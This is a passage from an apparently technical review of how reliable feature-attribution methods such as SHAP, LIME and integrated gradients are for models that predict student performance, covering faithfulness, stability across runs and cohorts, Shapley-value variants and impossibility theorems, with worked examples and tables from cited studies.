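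The ranking of methods under remove-and-retrain is therefore not much more reliable than the ranking under randomization. The case for retraining itself is stronger, because accuracy was 0.5% without it and 63.53% with it. This gap shows that a deletion test without retraining can measure almost entirely the damage to the image. It also weakens the evidence from Binder and colleagues' blurring experiment, which didn't use retraining, although blurred patches disturb an image less than grey ones. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

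### Extracted rules as a yardstick for student models

All of these experiments used images. For student models, Hooshyar and Yang (2024), in *Problems with SHAP and LIME in interpretable AI for education*, compared SHAP and LIME explanations with rules extracted using neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Towards responsible AI for education*, cite that study to support their view that some explanation methods have moved away from fidelity, meaning how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, and so may not consistently represent how the model decides. They also object that an explanation can leave out features the prediction depended on, as with the enrolment date.

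An explanation written as a rule, such as "flag every student who has solved no quizzes", makes its own predictions, so researchers can count how often it agrees with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give this rate of agreement as the usual definition of fidelity for explanations that can make decisions. But treating the rule as a true account of the model's reasoning also assumes that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

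The two-feature model of quizzes and videos shows how that can fail. If the school flags anyone whose predicted chance of passing is below 0.5, the rule about quizzes reproduces every decision (100% fidelity) without mentioning videos. SHAP, using a student who did neither as the reference, gives videos a score of 0.25 for the student who did both, so when measured against the rule, it has credited a feature that doesn't matter.

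SHAP and the rule appear to conflict because they explain different outputs of the same model. SHAP correctly shows that videos affect the predicted probability, which they raise from 0.6 to 0.9 for a student who has solved the quizzes. The rule explains the flag, which videos don't affect because they never move a student across the threshold. If SHAP is applied to the flag instead, it attributes the whole result to quizzes and none of it to videos, which matches the rule.

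The rule can also misdescribe the model. Suppose every student who solves the quizzes has downloaded the worksheet, and nobody else has. The rule "Flag everyone who has not downloaded the worksheet" then matches the model on every student in the records, even if the model gives downloads no weight. Only data on a student who did one without the other would reveal the error. If the rules come from a separate network trained on the same data, a mismatch with SHAP may mean only that the two networks work differently.

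Extracted rules are a sound standard for judging an explanation only if they describe the same model and output as the explanation, and still agree with the model when features that normally occur together are separated. Even then, they only approximate the model and need the same scrutiny as SHAP or LIME. A better test would use a model for which researchers know in advance which features determine its predictions. Yona and Greenfeld came close to this with paired photographs, where only one of the two could predict the label. Researchers could do the same with student records by making up the outcomes so that a single known feature determines who passes, training a model until it predicts those outcomes almost perfectly, and checking whether SHAP and LIME identify that feature.

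## Stability: whether similar cases get similar explanations

Suppose two students have almost identical records, and the school's software gives both the same chance of passing. The explanation for one student attributes the prediction mainly to quizzes, while the explanation for the other attributes it mainly to videos. A teacher who sees both explanations will wonder whether either is worth acting on.

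An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, or for repeated runs on the same input. An explanation can change because the input changed slightly, because the method drew different random samples, or because someone retrained the model, perhaps on a new cohort of students. These causes need different remedies, and a method can handle one well and another badly.

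### When the input barely changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input. For an input $x_i$, they search the neighbourhood for the worst case:

$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert_2}$$

Here $f$ is the explanation method rather than the model, so $f(x)$ is a list of attribution scores. The set $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. The result is a local Lipschitz estimate of how fast the explanation can change near $x_i$. It is local because explanations for very different students need not be similar.

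For example, suppose two students differ only by 0.05 in the share of quizzes they solved, and the explanation scores for quizzes and videos are (0.45, 0.25) for one student and (0.25, 0.45) for the other. Each score differs by 0.2, so the distance between the explanations is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.283$, and the ratio is 0.283 / 0.05, or about 5.7. The ratio is much lower for the invented quiz-and-video model. If a student who did everything had instead solved 95% of the quizzes, the Shapley value for quizzes would fall only from 0.45 to 0.43 and the value for videos would barely fall, giving a ratio of about 0.45.

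No value of the ratio counts as a pass, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need some care, because doubling all of a method's scores would also double its ratio.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring points when the model was a linear classifier, but considerably different ones when it was a small neural network. With handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the network's confidence but dramatically changed some explanations, especially those from LIME. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, a change that people could hardly see moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map looked remarkably different. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) also showed that tiny changes to an image can alter its saliency map while the prediction stays the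 same.

Overall, the model-agnostic methods were less stable than the gradient-based ones. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search tried only 40 nearby inputs for them, compared with 200 for the other methods, so it may have missed worse cases for LIME and SHAP. On the other hand, LIME can give different explanations for the same input. Unless researchers fix its random seed, the ratio includes that variation too, and dividing by a small distance magnifies it.

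Which method is more stable also depends on the model. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Learning Analytics*, predicted which students on a programming course were at high risk, and measured the largest change in the explanation relative to a change in the input (lower is more stable). With logistic regression, LIME scored 0.22 and SHAP 3.23. With a neural network, SHAP was slightly more stable, scoring 0.21 to LIME's 0.30. However, the network predicted poorly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high-risk student above a random low-risk one, was 0.588, and guessing gives 0.5.

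### Whether an unstable explanation is wrong

Similar cases may get different explanations because the model itself treats them differently. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features, so a faithful explanation has to change. If the school's model applies different rules to students who solved 49% and 51% of the quizzes, a teacher should know that.

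Theory supports part of this objection. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's smoothness around a case favors stable explanations there. An unstable explanation can therefore result from a model that is not smooth around the case, and replacing the explanation method may not help.

A model's gradient can change sharply even when its output hardly does, so the mastiff is not necessarily a counterexample. Take a model that predicts $0.5q + 0.001\sin(1000q)$ from the share $q$ of quizzes solved. The sine term never moves the prediction by more than 0.001, but it makes the slope $0.5 + \cos(1000q)$, which swings between −0.5 and 1.5. Plain gradients could therefore suggest that quizzes help one student and hurt a nearly identical one, which is no use to a teacher even though both gradients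 are correct.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including erratic ones. Someone trying to understand what the model has learned about students needs the influences that persist across similar cases. They argue that the explanation may then have to be more stable than the model itself. This is reasonable, but such an explanation is less faithful to the model because it leaves out something the model does.

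Taken far enough, the pursuit of stability produces nonsense. A method that gives every student the scores (0.45, 0.25) has a Lipschitz estimate of exactly zero, the best possible value, and tells the teacher nothing about any of them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows how a real method can move in that direction. It proves that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a continuous version of LIME have a Lipschitz constant of at most

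$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $f$ is now the model, $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the size of its steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. More noise always lowers this limit. But it also means averaging over a wider neighbourhood, so the explanation becomes less and less about the student in question.

### When the same input is written differently

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which neither the case nor the model's behaviour changes. They add a constant $m$ to every input and adjust the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it:

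$$x_2 = x_1 + m, \qquad b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

In one experiment, two networks with the same weights read the same handwritten digits, but the pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 for the first network and from −1 to 0 for the second. The two networks make the same prediction for every case. The researchers argue that a reliable method should therefore give both networks the same explanation.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, but gradient times input, a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input, failed. To see why, suppose a model predicts $0.2 + 0.4q$ and the school starts recording quizzes as a shortfall, $q' = q - 1$, so that a student who solved them all has 0 instead of 1 and a student who solved none has −1 instead of 0. The model becomes $0.6 + 0.4q'$ and its predictions stay the same, but gradient times input for the student who solved everything falls from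 0.4 to 0.

Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, the maps differed because zero represented black in one encoding and white in the other. With a black image as the baseline, the maps matched. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, and integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried.

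A user who knows about the shift can easily fix these failures by adding the same $m$ to the baseline, which keeps the difference between input and baseline, and so the scores, unchanged. The test therefore shows a danger in default baselines more than a flaw in the integral. This danger matters in practice because software often rescales data before it enters a model, and a "zero" in the rescaled data may represent an average student instead of one who did nothing. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since Guided Backpropagation passed it but failed the randomization tests.

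### When someone runs the method again

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so running it twice can produce different explanations of the same prediction. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features, then used LIME to explain its prediction for one patient 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and selected five features, but only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

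They measured the overlap between runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five features with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. For the tumour model, the average index over 20 runs was 0.59.

The result was much worse for a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements taken every hour for 24 hours (600 inputs). For two patients, the top-five lists had average scores of 0.26 and 0.18. Two lists that share only two of their five features score 0.25. The MOOC model that Swamy and colleagues explained has 420 inputs, so LIME's repeatability is worth checking there too.

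Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe why many inputs cause trouble. As the number of features grows, the nearest and farthest copies end up at almost the same distance from the case, and LIME's weights can no longer pick out a neighbourhood. They propose two measures of repeatability:

- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common.
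- The Coefficients Stability Index is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over features.

The second index is rather lenient, because wide intervals overlap easily. Visani and colleagues tested both indices on a model of Italian loan applicants, running LIME ten times for one person. The explanations were consistent when the neighbourhood width and regression penalty were sensible, but changed with each call when they were badly chosen.

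The obvious solution is to use more copies. Random error falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, tests whether one feature would probably still rank above the next in a fresh sample, and adds copies if not. With up to 100,000 copies, the top-five scores for the sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. This can take a lot of computation, since every copy is another query to the black box. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that cutting the number of queries is the best way to speed LIME up, but makes the inconsistency worse.

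*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions a less demanding option, fixing the random seed. Every run then gives the same explanation, but another seed would have given a different one, and the user can no longer notice this.

SHAP has the same problem when it relies on sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the case fixed but changed the 100 background records that KernelSHAP uses to fill in absent features. Many SHAP tutorials also use 100 records. For a neural network trained on 45,000 loan records, the highest-scoring feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the highest-scoring feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

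The scores had changed very little. Measured by ordinary distance, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from random variation. The order changed because several features had nearly equal scores, and a small change is enough to swap 0.31 and 0.30. The presentation is partly at fault, because a teacher who saw only a "top reason" might conclude more from the order than one who saw both scores with a margin of error.

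Hwang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces random background records with cluster averages, and its results varied far less between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the loan records, its top three features differed noticeably from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random records. Cluster averages define a slightly different quantity, so this difference isn't simply an error, but it shows that a repeatable explanation can measure something other than what was intended. Visani and colleagues similarly warn that LIME's explanations may agree with one another and still match the model poorly.

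### When the model or the students change

Retraining a model on the same data with a new seed can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues found that on their smaller datasets, of 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed SHAP's explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on the larger ones rerunning SHAP generally changed them more. A single university course often has only a few hundred students, so using more background samples may not be enough to make explanations of a model trained on its data dependable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models, comparing their attributions, and reporting the spread along with any average.

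Explanations are harder to compare across cohorts, because the students may really have changed. Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Learning Analytics*, studied this with records from a first-year accountancy course in Belgium over three academic years, from 2018–19 to 2020–21. They trained eight kinds of model to predict who would pass and ranked the features by SHAP importance. They then compared the rankings between years, checking which features they shared, whether those features had the same rank, and how well the full orders correlated. They used an economics course as a second test.

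The accountancy course ran in the autumn, so the pandemic did not affect the first two years, but teaching changed in the third because of Covid. This helps to separate ordinary variation from a known disruption. Tiukhova and colleagues based study advice on the features that stayed important across cohorts, since teachers often have only past students' data to go on. However, a ranking can change between cohorts without SHAP being at fault. Students who move from lecture halls to video calls may succeed for different reasons, and a faithful explanation of an updated model should then change too.

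Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction* that the cohort study did not examine whether rankings stay stable as a semester goes on. They recompute the explanations after every assessment from the fifth to the forty-second. This is closer to a teacher's situation, because a teacher who waits for the final ranking is too late to help.

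### A knowledge-tracing model whose rankings held

The best evidence that SHAP can be stable on student data comes from *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers used two sets of records from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. The 2012 set has 2,568,649 answers from 18,022 students, and the 2009 set, after cleaning, has 241,212 answers from 2,062 students. They computed 13 features from these records, including the difficulty of the problem, the student's past accuracy on the skill and the time since the student last practised it.

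Their model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of as many as 300 decision trees. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, can calculate Shapley values exactly, without sampling subsets of features. It still needs a rule for handling absent features, called a conditioning scheme. One scheme weights the branches of each tree by how much training data went down them, and the other replaces absent features with values from 1,000 training records.

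The researchers retrained the model on five random splits of the students for each of three seeds, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. They then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders:

| Rankings compared | 2009 data | 2012 data |
|---|---|---|
| Between splits (folds) | 0.994–0.996 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Between seeds | 0.996–1.000 | 1.000 |
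| Between conditioning schemes | 0.996 | 0.989 |

With 13 features, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of about 0.995, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.989. The lowest correlation in the table therefore reflects a very small change in ranking. On the 2012 data, the two schemes ranked the fourth and fifth features in opposite orders, did the same with the last two, and agreed on the other nine.

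This is strong evidence of stability, but the splits overlapped and drew on the same students, so they were not independent samples. The leading features' scores were also far apart. On the 2012 data, problem difficulty had an average score of 0.594 and the runner-up 0.322, while the variation between runs was below 0.01. Rankings are easy to reproduce when the gap is that large relative to the variation, but in the loan data the scores were close.

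Padi and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the top features and retraining. They compared TreeSHAP's ranking with random removal and two simpler measures. Split gain adds up how much the trees improved their fit by splitting on a feature, and permutation importance is the loss of performance after shuffling a feature's values. These are the AUCs on the 2012 data, where a lower figure means that the ranking found more important features:

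| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

TreeSHAP beat random removal at every step on both datasets but had no consistent advantage over the simpler measures. Its ranking is informative about the model, but a developer who only wants a global ranking could get one about as good without Shapley values.

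The checks also exposed a serious fault in the data. The original 2009 file repeats an answer once for each skill it involves, so 459,208 rows contained only 283,105 distinct answers. When the researchers calculated a student's accuracy over the last ten answers, a repeated row could include the answer the model was supposed to predict. On the repeated rows, this accuracy feature alone reached an AUC of 0.965. The model's AUC had risen from 0.805 to 0.817 when they removed another feature, which was an early sign of trouble.

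In the faulty data, recent accuracy ranked first, with an average SHAP value of 1.384. After the repair it ranked fifth, with 0.213, and Padi and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion that the two datasets warranted different teaching priorities. The SHAP values described the first model accurately, since it did depend on the leaked answers, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as a finding about learning.

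All these results concern global rankings of a tree model. Padi and colleagues did not test whether the explanation for a single student is stable or faithful, and they call this the most consequential work left to do. A stable average can hide changes in the explanations for individual students. Suppose the explanations give quizzes a score of 0.45 and videos 0.25 for half the students, and the reverse for the other half. If retraining swapped the two scores for every student, both averages would stay at 0.35, but every teacher would receive different advice.

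In one of their illustrative cases, the model gave a struggling student a 10.8% chance of answering correctly, and the two largest scores were nearly equal, at −1.254 for recent accuracy and −1.221 for past accuracy on the skill. A slight change could reverse their order. The reversal would matter little here because both features describe the same poor record, but it would matter if the second-largest score were for the difficulty of the problem, which calls for a different response from the teacher.

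## What attribution scores measure, and what they cannot show

A score that is the same on every run can still be easy to misread. Scores of 0.25 for quizzes and 0.25 for videos do not show that the model uses both, or that watching more videos would raise the prediction, though a teacher may draw either conclusion. The meaning of the scores depends on how the method fills in the features it treats as missing, and some questions cannot be answered from the scores however those features are filled in.

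### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

To fill in missing features, SHAP uses values from other students and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version uses only those students who match the known values. The interventional version uses all students, whether they match or not. For a student $x$, a randomly chosen student $X$ and a set $S$ of known features, the two averages are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

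where $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. The first is Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP. The second is their approximation, which agrees with it when the features are independent of one another.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example of what happens when they aren't. In school terms, a model outputs 1 if a student solved the quizzes and 0 otherwise. Half the students solve the quizzes. Those students always watch the videos too, and nobody else does. For a student who did both, the average outputs are:

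| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| quizzes | 1 | 1 |
| videos | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for videos differs. Everyone who watched the videos also solved the quizzes, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional average keeps the student's value for videos but draws the value for quizzes from the whole class, half of whom solved the quizzes.

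In the interventional version, quizzes add 0.5 whether they come first or second, and videos never add anything, so quizzes score 0.5 and videos score 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore averages 0.25, so videos get half the credit even though the model never uses them.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness audit, this could lead people to believe that a model uses a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

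Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's approximation is the right quantity to compute, and that it is a mistake to replace it with a more accurate estimate of the conditional average. They treat the software as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of one input, you set its value directly and leave the others as they were. It doesn't matter what causes students to watch videos, because the question is only about the software.

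They support this with experiments on linear models, where they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional scores came closer to this than the conditional ones. But for a linear model, the interventional formula gives exactly this value, so the experiments mainly confirm that the two versions measure different things.

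The conditional version is also useful because it can reveal when a model relies on a stand-in for something it should not use, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose a school's model has no access to family income but uses postcodes, which are closely related to it. If an auditor includes income among the features, the conditional version gives it some credit because the postcodes carry information about income, while the interventional version gives it none because the model doesn't use income itself.

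The conditional average is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average over the training records that match the student, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value is unique. If no other student has exactly the same average delay before watching a lecture, the delay alone identifies this student. Because the same is true of every other feature, whichever is considered first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal score. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide this.

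*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another version, which sets the known features by hand, as the interventional version does, but then lets the other features respond. Videos get credit for an indirect effect through quizzes if watching videos leads students to solve quizzes, but not if solving quizzes leads students to watch videos. To use this version, someone has to know which of these is true.

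Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the usual appeal to uniqueness is meaningless because there are so many versions of the Shapley value. Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique way to divide the credit once every set of features has a value, but it doesn't determine those values. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's theorem for SHAP. Always adding quizzes first, for example, meets all three of the theorem's requirements but doesn't give the Shapley value. To rule this method out, the theorem needs a fourth requirement, symmetry, under which two features that contribute equally must get equal scores.

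### Records that no student could have

The interventional version also has a drawback. Computing the 0.5 in the row for videos requires running the model on a student who watched the videos without solving the quizzes, and there are no such students. This does no harm here because the whole model is known. With a black box, the training data don't determine what the output should be for such a student, so the output could be almost anything.

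The same example shows how much this matters. Let the model still return 1 for students who did both and 0 for those who did neither. For the two kinds of student who don't exist, let it return $a$ (quizzes without videos) and $b$ (videos without quizzes). The interventional scores for a student who did both are then

$$\phi_{\text{quizzes}} = 0.25 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{videos}} = 0.25 - \frac{a-b}{4}$$

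All the credit goes to quizzes if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and to videos if $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. Both models make the same predictions for every real student, so no accuracy test on real students could distinguish them.

The interventional version is defensible because these models do differ. One responds to quizzes and the other to videos, which would matter if next year's students took quizzes without watching videos, or the reverse. A developer may well want to know that. But a teacher who wants to understand predictions for current students gets an answer that depends on hypothetical students.

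Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". They describe a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two. Filling in the third from another record almost always breaks this relationship. Activity records have many such relationships. If a course platform stores the number of sessions, their average length and the total time, the interventional version may run the model on a student with ten half-hour sessions and a total time of only 40 minutes. In the MOOC model that Swamy and colleagues explained, a mixed record might combine one student's replayed videos with another student's record of watching none that week.

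Inputs like these are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike any real case, so the model's outputs for them are weak evidence of how it handles real cases. LIME's altered copies have the same problem. People can also exploit a method's reliance on off-distribution inputs to produce misleading explanations. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) discusses this risk.

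One remedy is to train a second model that fills the gaps with realistic values. Sarpong and Commey point out that someone then has to check it too. For a course with 420 inputs per student and perhaps a few hundred students, the second model could be harder to get right than the one it helps to explain.

### When two features record the same thing

Kumar and colleagues show that scores from the conditional version depend on how many overlapping features, such as quizzes solved and quiz points, someone chose to include.

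Take the earlier quiz-and-video model, in a class where half the students solve the quizzes and half, independently, watch the videos. Now add a third column, quiz points, that always agrees with the quizzes column. The predictions stay the same for every student, but the scores for a student who did everything change:

| Feature | Without quiz points | With quiz points |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes | 0.24 | 0.12 |
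| Quiz points | – | 0.12 |
| Videos | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Videos now rank first. The two quiz scores add up to 0.233, slightly less than the original 0.238. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results, depending on whether the auditors counted a sensitive feature and its perfect stand-in as one feature or two.

With the interventional version, the scores depend instead on which copy the model uses. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on quizzes solved and the other on points. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. A faithful ranking must put quizzes above points for the first model and points above quizzes for the second. But a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must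 put every pair of features in order. The proof is formalized in Lean, a program that checks each step.

The paper also describes a remedy, averaging the scores over many equally good models. With $M$ models, the random variation in the scores falls in proportion to $1/M$, and features that carry the same information get about the same score, so the ranking no longer orders them. This seems a small loss in a school, because a teacher can use the knowledge that quiz activity matters to the prediction but gains little from knowing which of two nearly identical columns a particular training run favoured.

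### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined what attribution scores show about how a model would respond to a change in a feature. People often use scores for this purpose, for example to find out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the prediction, or whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

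The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the comparison data.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way close to the case and consist of simple linear pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. Finally, some of the comparison data must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

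Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as a prediction that rises with the feature and one that falls, and decides between them using only the scores. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognizing the first kind and specificity the probability of recognizing the second, each for the model where the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

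A coin toss reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result.

A comparison of two single-feature models shows why. The feature is the share of videos that a student replays, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the class. In both models, the predicted chance of passing rises linearly from 0.2 to a peak of 0.8, then falls linearly back to 0.2, since some replaying might suggest diligence and a lot might suggest difficulty. The peak is at a replay share of 0.6 in model A and 0.4 in model B.

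| For a student who replays half the videos | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average prediction for the class | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for replaying | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of replaying slightly more | rises | falls |

When a model has only one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the prediction minus the average, which is 0.2 in both models. A reader cannot tell from this score whether the student is approaching the peak or already past it.

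The general proof is similar. Whatever the model's behaviour near the case, one can change the function further away until the average gives any chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model responds to only one feature, that feature must get the same score as it would in a model with no other features.

A feature can also score zero when it does affect the prediction. If the prediction equals the share of videos a student replays, and the average student replays half, then a student who replays half gets a score of zero, even though the prediction rises steadily with replaying. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The scores alone don't justify that conclusion.

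The plain gradient, which is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, answers the question for very small changes. For larger changes, it too can mislead. Model A's gradient is positive, but going from half the videos to 90% of them lowers the prediction from 0.7 to 0.35.

### Whether the theorem matters for trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the theorem is about the worst case and a real model is unlikely to have the worst possible shape. The first is a calculation for a family of curves too simple for the theorem to cover, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. In the setting they analyse, the sign of the score still disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

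The second answer comes from experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. The experiments used ten neural networks per dataset and explained 20 cases per network. Each feature was then changed on its own by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to see how the network's output actually changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying which features the network was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

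None of the eight datasets came from education, and the networks for tables were small, so the results may not apply to every student model. SHAP would do much better than a coin toss on a model that is nearly linear, or on one whose developers had forced it never to lower a prediction when a student solves more quizzes. In the second case, though, the user already knows the direction of the effect from that constraint and doesn't need the score to find it.

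The theorem is about what people can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP's do. Sarpong and Commey's survey incorrectly describes it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

If the question is how the model responds to a change, it is simpler to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many tries this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The probability that $n$ random tries find it is at least

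$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a change of up to 0.05 in the feature and a response of 0.01 in the output, five queries have about a 92% chance of succeeding. The number of queries needed grows very quickly when several features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. But a teacher's question is often about one feature, and then a handful of queries gives a more reliable answer than SHAP. The altered records may still describe students who don't exist, so the answer is about how the software behaves, not what would happen to a student.

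### Features that make no difference to the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever the other features are and contain nothing unnecessary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score, give a relevant feature a score of zero, or do both for the same prediction. They can also rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

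The first problem arises in a simple model that predicts a pass for everyone except students who both skip the quizzes and miss a deadline. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and one student solved the quizzes but missed a deadline. Solving the quizzes guarantees a predicted pass, so the missed deadline does not affect this student's prediction. But the model's average output is 0.75 for all students and only 0.5 for those who missed a deadline. The deadline therefore contributes −0.25 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for an average score of −0.125. The quizzes get 0.375. Both versions of SHAP give the same result here because the features are independent.

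Three features are enough for the second problem. A model predicts a pass in two situations:

- The student solved the quizzes and either watched the videos or posted in the forum.
- The student skipped the quizzes, watched the videos and did not post.

Suppose all eight combinations are equally common, and take a student who did all three things. Quizzes and forum posts together guarantee a pass, but neither does so alone, so posting is relevant. Posting raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when only quizzes come before it in the order, and lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5 when only videos do. It changes nothing in the other four orders, so the two effects cancel and posting's Shapley value is exactly 0.

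*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, so more samples wouldn't fix the problem. The proof covers some Boolean functions (those with only yes/no inputs and outputs), however many variables they have. It doesn't establish how common such functions are, so we can't use it to estimate how often a trained student model would have the problem.

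*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and calls any tool that rests on Shapley values "fundamentally flawed". The examples don't support quite so strong a conclusion. The −0.125 reasonably answers a different question, since a missed deadline does lower the expected prediction when nothing else is known about the student. The zero for posting is harder to defend, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that posting doesn't affect the prediction. A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide large effects in opposite directions.

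### Corrected scores

The same researchers have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the characteristic function, the rule $v$ that gives each set of features its value, so the averaging over orders can stay the same.

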